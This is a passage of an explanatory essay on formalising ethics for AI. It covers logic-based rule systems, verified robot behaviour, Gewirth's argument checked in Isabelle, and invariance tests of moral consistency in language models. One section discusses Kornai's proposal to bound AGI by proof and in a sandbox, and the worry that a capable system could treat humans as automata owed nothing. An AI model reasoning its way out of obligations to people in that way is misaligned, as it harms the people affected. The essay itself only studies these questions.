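The other consequence arises because the predicates can only be true or false. An action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a thousand both make `endanger_human_life` true, so they tie at the top level. If they also tie at every other level, the program requests help with a choice that almost everyone would find easy.

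It can also choose the worse option. For example, a hall with a thousand people in it is on fire. A false announcement would get all but one of them out, while a true one would leave all thousand in danger. Both options violate protection of life and cause serious harm, so the assistant chooses by the lower-priority properties and makes the true announcement.

Drechsler and Plump call their scheme intentionally simple and suggest extensions such as quantitative risk. Counting the people in danger would fix the fire example but leave the strict order unchanged, so a substantial danger to one life would still outweigh serious but non-fatal injuries to any number of people.

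Some designers replace true-or-false predicates with scores and require each score to stay above a threshold. The Conscience by Design Initiative (2025), founded by Aleksandar Rodić, describes an ethical state by three numbers, called TIS, HAI and SRQ. It aims to make immeasurable ethical concepts measurable, and it interprets the numbers' behaviour through Lyapunov stability, a method for showing that a system stays near an equilibrium or returns to it. A stability proof describes how the scores change over time, but it doesn't establish that they measure the intended values. For example, if a designer scores truthfulness by the share of statements that carry a citation, the score could provably recover to 0.9 after every disturbance even while the system invents its citations. To find out whether a score measures the intended value, someone has to compare it with people's judgements of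 actual cases.

### What earlier proofs established

Researchers built programs that filter actions on ethical grounds long before Formal Raising. In 2008 the roboticist Ronald Arkin presented a design for autonomous weapons that included an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any proposed action that violates constraints drawn from the laws of war. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, notes that some of those laws are very hard to turn into constraints. For example, an attack must not cause harm out of proportion to its military objective, and Nallur knew of no governor that could assess this. A current language model could estimate proportionality, but the governor's guarantee would then depend on the estimate being right.

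Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues later proved two results about such choices for a program that controls an autonomous vehicle by selecting among plans. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) summarises them. The program never executes a plan that it has represented as unethical unless it has no ethical plan available. If every available plan violates some principle, it executes the least unethical one. These results do not cover harms that the program has not represented, so it can still execute a plan that causes them.

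The 2015 paper shows in more detail how much such a theorem can leave out. Its robot has a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, first for humans and then for the robot. Dennis and colleagues placed the robot and two simulated humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could try to head them off. The researchers then used a model checker, which explores every possible execution of a program and tests a property on each.

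They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They instead proved a weaker property, that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

This property holds for both humans, but a probabilistic version of the analysis showed that the first human never fell into the hole, while the second had about a 72% probability of falling in. The robot's opening move always took it to a far corner, and from there the hole blocked its way whenever the second human needed help. Because the robot had no safe path, the theorem placed no requirement on it. Varying the opening move would have changed the outcome, but the theorem does not cover opening moves.

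Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine by itself. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. The model checker covered all 65,536 cases. It confirmed, for instance, that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This is a complete check that the engine applies its ranking correctly to its predictions. The predictions come from a simulator that simulates only one action ahead, so the robot may walk into a position from which every next move is bad. The designers supply the ranking, and the engine applies it regardless of context.

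### Obligations that can be broken

The clinic's original formula, "`disclosed` is never true", describes what happens, so it becomes false once a disclosure occurs. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has separate symbols for what ought to happen. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which concerns research that uses financial data to study mental health, lists the usual ones: O for obligation, P for permission and F for prohibition. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so F(disclose) means the same as O(not disclose). The framework adds G, for "always", so that its rules can apply over time. With these symbols, a rule against disclosure can remain in force after someone has broken it.

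That matters because many rules say what to do after a violation. The clinic might adopt these:

- The assistant ought not to disclose a diagnosis.
- It ought to be that, if the assistant does not disclose, it sends no breach notice.
- If the assistant does disclose, it ought to send the patient a breach notice.

Suppose the assistant discloses a diagnosis. In standard deontic logic, the first two rules imply that it ought not to send a notice, while the third implies that it ought to. The logic does not allow both obligations, so the rules and the disclosure together produce a contradiction. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) avoids this problem by using Carmo and Jones's system, in which an obligation can be conditional on circumstances. "Given a disclosure, send a notice" is then consistent with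 "do not disclose".

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) wrote requirements for fairness and explainability as formulas in a logic of obligations over time. They used automated theorem provers to check these requirements against COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a system that predicts loan outcomes. They report that both systems failed some key fairness and non-discrimination properties.

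This result is more useful than a proof about a toy grid because the violations were in systems that affect people. But how serious a failure is depends on the formula. Some fairness properties cannot all hold at once when base rates differ between groups, so a system can fail one because it satisfies another.

The same approach can apply to systems that learn by trial and error. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give one algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations and another that modifies its policy until the agent meets them. They demonstrate both algorithms on small grid worlds and simplified models of neural policies.

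### Testing the reasons for an action

A formula such as O(not disclose) forbids disclosure whatever the reasons for it. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) instead evaluate an act together with the agent's reasons, as an action plan of the form "if conditions C hold for agent *a*, then *a* does A", where C lists everything the agent takes to justify the action. From an ethical principle and a plan they derive a test proposition, a factual claim that must be true for the plan to be ethical. The principle comes from philosophy and only the test proposition is checked by observation, so the method respects Hume's gap by not deriving an "ought" from an "is".

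Their main principle comes from Kant. An agent's reasons must be consistent with everyone's acting in the same way for the same reasons. In symbols, a plan passes only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ⇒ₓ means that agent *x* takes C to justify A, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent *a* can rationally believe that". The whole formula means that *a* can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s own reasons still applied and *a* still acted on them.

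A shoplifter plans to take a watch because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, shops would tighten security, and she could no longer get away with it. The test proposition is false, so the plan is unethical. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

A designer might have to program when an ambulance uses its siren. Suppose the software uses it whenever that would shorten the journey. If every ambulance did this on every trip, drivers might start to ignore sirens, and using them would no longer save time. A survey of drivers could provide evidence on whether this would happen.

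John Hooker (the co-author, not the philosopher Brad Hooker) answers the common objection that principles have exceptions in a paper in the proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). He says that a principle of this kind always applies to an action together with its rationale, so the relevant context is already in C. "Use the siren when it saves time" fails, but "use the siren when a patient is in danger and it saves time" would probably pass. Because these are different plans, the principle needs no exception for emergencies.

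This test seems to give the right answers in the clinic's cases. Suppose the clinic plans to sell diagnoses because employers will pay and patients confide in their doctors. If every clinic did this, patients would confide much less, so the plan fails. But if every clinic told treating doctors the diagnoses of unconscious patients whose lives were at risk, this would not destroy anyone's trust.

Hooker's reply works only if C states the real reasons. A designer who wanted to sell diagnoses could narrow the plan until it applied to one employer and a handful of patients who would never find out. Everyone could adopt that plan without much effect on trust. Kim and colleagues rule this out by requiring C to be the most general set of conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. A person can at least ask herself what her reasons are, but a program has only the conditions that someone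 typed in, and no formula in the scheme checks whether they are the most general ones. Particularists could say that the judgement they care about has moved from the rule to the description of the case.

Another of their principles, respect for autonomy, shares a weakness with true-or-false predicates. Broadly, it forbids a plan that the agent must rationally believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plans. In one example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car that has another car close behind it. Braking is allowed, because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is improbable. Not braking is forbidden, because it is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. That verdict seems right when a collision behind is fairly unlikely, but it would be the same if the car behind carried five people and had a one in a hundred chance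 of stopping. Another principle requires the agent to maximise expected welfare, but only among options that pass the other tests, and here only braking does.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), an earlier version of the work, describes the principles as necessary conditions that may not be jointly sufficient, so a plan that passes every test could still be wrong.

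### Deriving a principle by machine

A ranking or a test still rests on principles that somebody chose. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to remove the choice, by arguing that anyone who acts at all must accept a certain moral principle or contradict themselves. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent acts for some purpose, and therefore regards that purpose as good.
2. The agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose whatever, and so must regard them as necessary goods.
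3. The agent must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
4. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

*Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) proposes using Gewirth's argument to restrain highly capable AI systems. No machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass, because it is mathematically impossible. Kornai hoped that a formal proof of Gewirth's conclusion would constrain any rational machine in the same way, whatever its goals.

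Fuenmayor and Benzmüller then wrote the argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. It verifies the whole derivation in under a second on an ordinary laptop. They found that Gewirth's original argument was missing some premises, and they supplied them. They call the problems minor. Isabelle can check that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. Among those it takes as given are:

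- An agent who acts for a purpose regards it as good.
- Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.
- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then on that condition it ought to come about.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not possible.

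The third premise, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add, crosses Hume's gap between is and ought by turning a fact about what an agent must value into an obligation. An egoist could accept that she has reason to pursue her own well-being but deny that anyone else ought to accommodate it. The formal language cannot express her position because its symbol for obligation doesn't specify whose obligation it is.

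The derivation is valid, but its last premise is false if we read it literally, because "exactly when" works in both directions. The premise implies that if an incurable disease makes a patient's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with her.

A second program, which searches for counterexamples and models, confirmed that the premises do not contradict one another by finding a model in which they are all true. That model has only one individual and two possible situations, so it does not show that the premises could all be true in a world where two people need the same scarce medicine.

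The formalisation improves the philosophical debate by making Gewirth's argument easier to examine. Kornai quotes a critic, Kai Nielsen, who thought that Gewirth's thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find out where. Nielsen had to search for an error in a book of almost 400 pages, while a critic today can examine a page or two of axioms. Anyone who accepts all the axioms has to accept the conclusion.

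Even a sound proof would constrain a machine less than Kornai's comparison with squaring the circle suggests. Squaring the circle is impossible, whereas a machine can violate someone's rights and be at most inconsistent. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with it all the time. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) welcome the formalisation but describe much of the rest of their programme as a research plan. They propose to develop such systems in a sandbox with theorem provers as the only tools.

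The machine would also have to recognise people as agents. In the formalisation this is automatic, because one axiom makes agency an essential property, so anyone who is an agent from her own perspective is an agent from everyone else's. A real system would have to infer this from what it observes, and Kornai doubts that it would do so reliably. It could accept the whole proof but classify human beings as simple automata, and so conclude that it had no obligations to them.

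## Encoding a value as indifference to irrelevant changes

Gewirth's argument extends one agent's rights to everyone because the reasoning is the same whoever the agent is. Some researchers propose building this kind of impartiality directly into an AI system. They choose symmetries, such as swapping two people's names, and require the system's judgements to stay the same under them, rather than writing down what is right.

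### Treating like cases alike

Under Kant's test, an agent's reasons must be ones that everyone could act on. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), turned this idea into a claim about the logic of moral words. Anyone who calls an act wrong must also call wrong every act with the same general features, no matter who is in each role. In one of Hare's examples, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If B says he ought to imprison A, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him, unless he can find a difference between the two debts other than who the people are.

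Real cases always differ somehow, so somebody has to decide which differences count. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which puts Kant's test into a formal logic, has to make that decision explicit. If someone plans to make a false promise to Jan, the universal version can't have everyone making a false promise to Jan at the same time and place. The logic therefore replaces Jan with anyone who would be an equivalent substitute for the agent's purposes, so the verdict depends on what counts as equivalent. The paper also leaves the agent's circumstances out of the plan, because people could tailor the circumstances until the plan passed. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson include them.

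Social choice theory, the study of rules for group decisions, has an exact version of impartiality. A voting rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots. Majority rule is anonymous, but so is a rule that declares every election a tie. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (a win or a tie) and meets three conditions:

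- Anonymity: exchanging ballots between voters doesn't change the result.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches candidates, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if a candidate is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards that candidate, the candidate wins.

A rule that always elects the candidate with fewer votes is anonymous and neutral. Only responsiveness excludes it, by requiring that a vote for a candidate count in that candidate's favor.

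### Invariance and equivariance

Let *x* be an input, *g* a change to it and *f* the system's judgement. The judgement is invariant under the change if

f(g·x) = f(x)

It is equivariant if a change to the input produces a matching change *g′* in the output:

f(g·x) = g′·f(x)

Anonymity is an invariance and neutrality is an equivariance. *Alignment from equivariance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that "moral consistency", once formalised, may simply be equivariance. Suppose a user tells an assistant that Ahmed has embezzled money. If the assistant answers "report this person to the police", changing Ahmed to Colin should not change the answer, which is invariance. If it answers "report Ahmed to the police", the new answer should name Colin, which is equivariance. An engineer can test this by checking that changing the name before asking gives the same sentence as asking first and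 then changing the name in the answer.

The idea comes from image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so shifting the picture shifts the network's response by the same amount. This property, called equivariance, holds for every picture, including ones unlike the training data. The post cites work in which an equivariant image network needed about a tenth of the usual data. Its author hopes that a rater's single thumbs-down could likewise teach a language model about every equivalent situation, but admits to having no method for making a network equivariant to a moral principle. A programmer can write a function that shifts a picture, but nobody knows how to write one that turns a situation into all the morally equivalent ones.

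When a programmer can write the change, averaging gives an exact symmetry. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small network on data from the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Its preference between two groups should not depend on which group the programmer lists first, but in practice it did. They therefore run the network in both orders. If *s*(A, B) is its probability of preferring the group listed second, they use

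p(B over A) = ½ [s(A, B) + 1 − s(B, A)]

Suppose the network gives B a probability of 0.7 when B comes second and 0.5 when B comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. The two averages add up to 1 for any pair of groups, and the order can't affect the choice because each average includes both orders.

The method works for any finite set of swaps that a program can carry out, provided the output is a number. It can take a lot of computation, since ten people have 3,628,800 possible orders. It also guarantees very little about ethics. The network matched people's choices in 77% of the scenarios kept back for testing. It treats left and right alike, but it learned to rank people by type. Goel, Das and Chopra estimated that the presence of a pregnant woman raised a group's chance of being preferred by 12 percentage points, while a criminal lowered it by 10, an old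 woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4.

### The proposal from physics

*Moral gauge theory* (Diacoumis, 2025), a self-described speculative post, proposes a more ambitious symmetry. Developers often train a model on a reward function learned from human ratings, which may fail in situations unlike those the raters saw. The laws of physics keep working in new situations, and many are connected with symmetries. Diacoumis therefore treats moral evaluation as a field, a quantity with a value at every point, where each point is a possible text. One term in the equation penalises very different scores for texts with similar meanings, and another contains the moral principles.

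A moral framework, such as utilitarianism, is then like a choice of coordinates. Changing frameworks is like a gauge transformation, which changes how physicists describe a system but not what they can observe. Whatever stays the same in every framework would be a "coordinate-independent moral truth".

The equation is the one for electromagnetism. In quantum mechanics, its symmetry acts on a wavefunction ψ, which has a size and an angle at each point. Rotating the angle by α multiplies ψ by *e*^(iα), which changes ψ but not its squared size, |ψ|². Physicists can observe |ψ|², a probability density, but not ψ itself.

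Moral scores would fit this symmetry badly. A half turn multiplies a number by −1. If positive scores mean approval and negative scores mean disapproval, a half turn swaps the two without changing the squared size. The invariant would show how strong a judgement was but not whether it was for or against. Another group of transformations might avoid this problem, but Diacoumis doesn't name one.

Diacoumis raises five objections and concedes much of the ground to each:

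| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The equation can't be a universal moral theory. | It isn't one, and it doesn't yet have a gauge group. The claim is only that the mathematics of reward functions allows such symmetries. |
| Moral frameworks may differ too deeply to share an invariant. | Then the reward function won't generalise, and we should throw it out. |
| Nobody can know which symmetries are correct. | True, because morality gives no measurable feedback. But texts with similar meanings should presumably get similar evaluations. |
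| It isn't clear how to implement the proposal. | Perhaps by adding a penalty during training for evaluations that lack the invariance. |
| The reward may be a proxy for what we want. | Proxies may turn out to be more brittle, so a missing invariance could expose them. This needs more thought. |

The suggestion about similar meanings is risky, because penalizing different scores for similar texts could push together the scores of texts that most people judge differently. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of sentences such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". The sentences share their subject and most of their words, but most people would complete them differently.

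Diacoumis also appeals to Noether's theorem, by which symmetries give rise to conserved quantities, and argues that if the moral field had conservation laws, they would hold even in unfamiliar situations. *Metriplector* (2026), a paper on neural network design, states the theorem's conditions. The system's equations of motion must follow from an action, which assigns a number to each possible history of the system. The action must also stay the same under a continuous family of transformations, which includes arbitrarily small changes.

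A physicist can rotate an experiment by a thousandth of a degree, but nobody can swap a thousandth of two names. Name-swapping is a discrete symmetry, so Noether's theorem gives no conserved quantity for it. The gauge proposal does involve continuous transformations, but without a named group and a complete action there is nothing to derive a moral conservation law from. (Idealised training does conserve some combinations of a network's weights, but this does not fix the network's verdicts.)

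### Sixteen rules, of which four survive

A symmetry can eliminate most of the possible rules. Suppose the accused is either Ahmed or Colin, and is either guilty or innocent. A rule assigns "condemn" or "don't condemn" to each of these four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. If the verdict must not depend on the name, only four remain.

| Rule | Ahmed guilty | Ahmed innocent | Colin guilty | Colin innocent |
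|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn everyone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Condemn no one | no | no | no | no |
| Condemn only the guilty | yes | no | yes | no |
| Condemn only the innocent | no | yes | no | yes |

With ten names there would be twenty cases and 1,048,576 rules, and the same four would remain. The symmetry removes every rule that treats people differently because of their names, but it keeps both the just rule and its exact opposite. If the designer also requires the verdict to depend on guilt, the two rules that ignore guilt are removed. A single labelled case, such as "condemn Ahmed when he is guilty", then removes the rule that condemns only the innocent.

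The designer could instead declare guilt irrelevant and let names count. Four rules would again remain: condemn everyone, no one, only Ahmed or only Colin. The mathematics is the same either way. Treating guilt as relevant and names as irrelevant is a moral judgement, which the designer has to make before writing any formula.

Even names are sometimes relevant. *Alignment from equivariance* suggests that if someone had assaulted Ahmed rather than Colin, an assistant might reasonably ask different questions, presumably because the motive could have been racial. Image recognition has similar exceptions. If every satellite photograph has the same scale, a network that ignores size may be unable to tell a truck from a toy truck on a lawn.

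### MORPH-1K

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduces MORPH-1K, a large test of whether language models ignore irrelevant changes. The researchers asked models to list the morally relevant features of a story, then added distracting material and asked again. A model that recognises what matters should give much the same list both times. Comparing the lists requires neither a human answer key nor another language model as judge.

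They had GPT-5.4 write 4,532 stories of about a hundred words, rejected 318 with an automatic word-scoring tool, and selected 1,000. These cover 50 combinations of moral themes, such as care, cheating and loyalty, in four settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The distracting material was of three kinds:

- A short narrative before the story, with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood. One describes a picnic, and another a drunk stranger grabbing your sleeve.
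- Extra details inside the story.
- An unrelated conversation with a chatbot before the story.

Because the narratives came in three moods, each model faced five noisy conditions.

This encoding depends on the additions being irrelevant. Kilov and colleagues used narratives that an earlier team had selected by hand, and drew the chat histories at random from a public collection. GPT-5.4 wrote the extra details, and the researchers accepted a modified story only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words had fallen. GPT-5.4 then edited the stories again to add features that might matter morally in other stories. Two experts checked the detailed versions and stopped after 30 stories, by which point they had agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

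One of the published examples is still open to dispute. Anika wants to replace her family's ritual for sharing out the care of older relatives with a paid agency. The details added to the example include a ticking clock, creaking chairs and the fact that Anika works as a nurse. The clock is surely irrelevant, but her job may matter, and counting moral words can't determine whether it does. A nurse may judge better whether the agency's care is good enough, and her relatives may think she owes them more help.

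To compare two lists, the researchers used a separate model to turn each feature into a vector, so that features with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. They scored the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. They then matched each feature in one list to the closest feature in the other and averaged the scores to get the similarity of the lists. Since one list may be longer, they did this in both directions.

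A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own, because any two lists of moral features sound somewhat alike. So for each model they also compared its answers for 500 pairs of unrelated stories. The average similarity, which they call the floor, ranged from 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

All eight models, released between February and April 2026, scored well above their floors in every condition. Mean similarity ranged from 0.80 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, and the smallest gap between a score and its floor was about 0.16. But the noise significantly changed the number of features listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items, but they can't rule out that some of these changes were moral changes that their measure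 missed.

An average can hide the loss of one decisive feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean story, one of which is that the patient did not consent. In the noisy version, it finds the other nine, which match at 0.88, but omits the lack of consent, whose closest match scores 0.60. The average is 0.852, about what the best models achieved.

To check that the measure could detect failure, the researchers ran a far smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. Several of its scores were at or below about 0.61, the average floor of the eight main models, so the measure can detect unstable answers. But the noise may not have caused the instability, since a model this weak might give two different lists for the same clean story. Comparing repeated answers to clean stories would settle this and show how close 0.86 is to the best possible score.

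Kilov and colleagues describe invariance as necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. Like the rule that condemns everyone, a model that answered every story with "honesty, fairness and the welfare of those affected" would score perfectly on invariance because its answer would never change.

### Verdicts that move when they shouldn't

The optimistic result is about lists of features, and a model can list the same features twice but weigh them differently each time. Studies that measured verdicts have found much less stability, mostly in smaller or older models.

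The mood narratives in MORPH-1K came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which was inspired by experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful. Shaw and colleagues put the narratives before everyday moral questions and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Across four models and 500 situations, the average size of the change ranged from 6 to 48 percentage points. Unpleasant narratives generally made the models more disapproving of other people. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made some of them worse. Three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters, and the effects were smaller on GPT-4.1.

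Any such test needs a baseline for how often a model's verdict changes when the question stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this by asking four models from 2024 and 2025 each question three times, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of dilemmas. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, so most of those changes may have been due to chance. Changing the point of view, for instance by retelling the story in the third person, altered 24.3%.

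That is close to a direct test of Hare's principle. The retelling changes who is speaking but not what anyone did, so by Hare's standard the verdict should stay the same. Changing the instructions affected the verdicts even more. The researchers asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for it afterward, or removed the instructions altogether, and the model gave the same verdict in all three versions in only 35.7% of cases.

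The user's identity arguably shouldn't matter either. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) tested two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each conversation, the user first talked about their work in one of twenty jobs, without expressing a moral view, then asked the model to rate the wrongness of one act, such as killing, deceiving or breaking the law, from 0 to 100. The 12,000 conversations covered every combination of model, job and act 30 times.

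The user's job had a statistically significant effect on both models' ratings of every act. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points between jobs, and its rating for depriving someone of pleasure by 36.8. When the user was a judge, it rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing. Gemini's widest range was 21.7 points, also for breaking the law, while its ratings for killing stayed close to 99.5.

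Fourie and colleagues also report η², the share of the variation in ratings that the job accounts for:

η² = variation between jobs / (variation between jobs + variation within jobs)

η² was 0.727 for deception in GPT-4.1 mini and 0.106 for killing in Gemini. η² can be high even when the shift is small, because a small difference between jobs accounts for most of the variance when repeated answers barely vary. The range in points better indicates what a user would notice.

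The study had no neutral condition, because in pilot runs the models guessed a profession even when the user hadn't mentioned one. It therefore shows that ratings differ between jobs, but not what rating the models would give if they assumed no profession. The study does not treat all the variation as error. It expects answers about killing to differ between a soldier in combat and a doctor caring for dying patients, and asks where the acceptable limits lie.

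Interpreting higher inconsistency figures requires checking what the researchers changed. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists, and presented each scenario in three framings. With Gemini's help, they translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions. Up to 78% of pairs were contradictory, depending on the scenario and the school of thought. But the framings differed in style and also reflected "slightly different moral tensions", which may justify some of the contradictory answers.

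### Changes that should alter the verdict

A model can pass every invariance test by always giving the same answer. To catch this, a tester also needs changes that should alter the answer, such as a change from guilty to innocent.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 models respond to such changes. They made up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for a good reason. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with family or friends. Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

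They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to relationships (12.2 points), then to emotion (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most to benefits. Agreement on the original dilemmas didn't predict agreement on the shifts. One model, OpenHermes 2.5, matched people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts after emotional descriptions correlated fairly well with theirs (0.61). So a tester who compares only verdicts on the original dilemmas could miss whether a model responds to the right things.

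Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no irrelevant changes for comparison. Without that control, a tester can't tell how much of a shift in a model's choices comes from the family relationship and how much from altering the text at all. Shaw and colleagues, who worked with dilemmas from the same collection, found that irrelevant narratives moved the models' choices by 10 to 21 points on average. Those shifts went in either direction, so they can't simply be subtracted from the shifts Sauter and Schirmer measured.

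The two teams also treat emotion differently. Shaw and colleagues use emotional material unrelated to the dilemma as a distraction. Sauter and Schirmer count a vivid description of the victims' screams as morally relevant, even though the outcomes stay the same. In one small model, the researchers could turn the sensitivity up or down by adding a vector to its activations. Someone would therefore have to choose the setting, and a legal adviser and a bereavement counsellor might reasonably want different ones.

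A better test combines both kinds of change for each case. For the clinic's assistant, a tester might start with a request from an employer for a diagnosis and make these edits:

| Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Swap the names of two patients | Still refuse |
| Mention that it is raining | Still refuse |
| Add the patient's free and informed consent | Disclose |
| Replace the employer with a doctor treating the unconscious patient | Disclose |

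The tester should report separately how often irrelevant edits and relevant edits change the answer. If irrelevant edits change 5% of answers and relevant edits change 6%, the assistant is stable because it barely responds to any edit. A relevant edit should count as a pass only when the answer changes in the expected direction, since an assistant that disclosed information without consent and refused to disclose it with consent would change its answer every time.

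The edits should be similar in size, or the tester may measure how much text changed. This is easy to get wrong. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, the moral pairs differ by 4.2 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, but the added pairs about etiquette, prudence and similar norms differ by 7.7. The paper also reports that its estimates are too high because the researchers used the same pairs to select parts of the models and to make the estimates. A clinic that adjusts its assistant until it passes a set of edits should then test it on new ones.

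*Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes a combined test of whether a model follows John Rawls's theory of justice, in which fair rules are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in society. The model's answer should stay roughly the same whatever demographic identity the tester assigns to it, but should depend on what the veil hides. The paper recommends using invented societies with unfamiliar group names, and cases that reverse the usual relations of status. A model that always favours the group disadvantaged in its training data will fail when the tester makes that group privileged. A test that only swapped the model's own identity would not detect this bias.

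### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, and needs correct answers to compare with the system's. Researchers often take these answers from moral dilemmas, but philosophers design dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, not to test for a right answer. The Moral Machine data contain only people's opinions, so treating them as correct answers ignores Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be.

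More generally, LaCroix and Luccioni say, anyone who scores answers as morally correct assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Even if such facts exist, no dataset could cover all the rare situations in the world, and in ethics a rare mistake can be very harmful. They worry that a company could advertise its product as more ethical than a competitor's based on a score that doesn't measure how ethical either product is.

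Invariance tests avoid part of this objection. They compare a system's answers with one another, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any dilemma. They also don't assume that moral facts exist. Hare thought that moral judgements prescribe actions rather than describe facts, but he still held that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about relevantly similar cases.

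The tester still has to decide which cases are alike, and people can dispute that as much as they dispute verdicts. Shaw and colleagues call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual" and say they can't validate their own distractors for every purpose. Kilov and colleagues also start from human judgements. They cite earlier comparisons with people as evidence that models identify the right features in clean stories, then test whether noise disturbs this. If the models were wrong about the clean stories, their answers could stay the same under noise and still be wrong. Adding changes that should alter the verdict requires more moral judgement, because the tester also has to decide which way the verdict should move.

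Invariance tests that work by sampling can also miss rare situations, because even a thousand stories are a finite dataset. Building a symmetry into the system avoids this problem. For example, averaging over both orders of two groups removes the effect of order for every pair of groups, including pairs nobody has thought of. However, this guarantees only that one symmetry.

LaCroix and Luccioni suggest talking about values rather than ethics, because this makes people say which values they mean and whose they are. When a value is encoded as a symmetry, that means listing publicly which changes the system must ignore and who chose them. A borrower could then see that the lender's program ignores her name, and ask why it does not ignore her postcode.

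## Enforcing a learned constraint on a neural network's hidden state

To enforce a symmetry, a programmer has to write code for the change that should make no difference, and to enforce a written rule, they have to define its variables. Nobody knows how to do either completely for a value such as privacy. Some researchers therefore let a program learn from labelled examples which hidden states are safe, and then adjust a language model's hidden state as it writes to keep it within that set.

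### Hidden states and barriers

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers that each transform it. The list at a given layer is called the hidden state. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, it contains 1,536 numbers. These numbers depend on the user's request and everything the model has written so far, so the word "Tuesday" has different hidden states in a reply about bin collections and a reply about an oncology ward.

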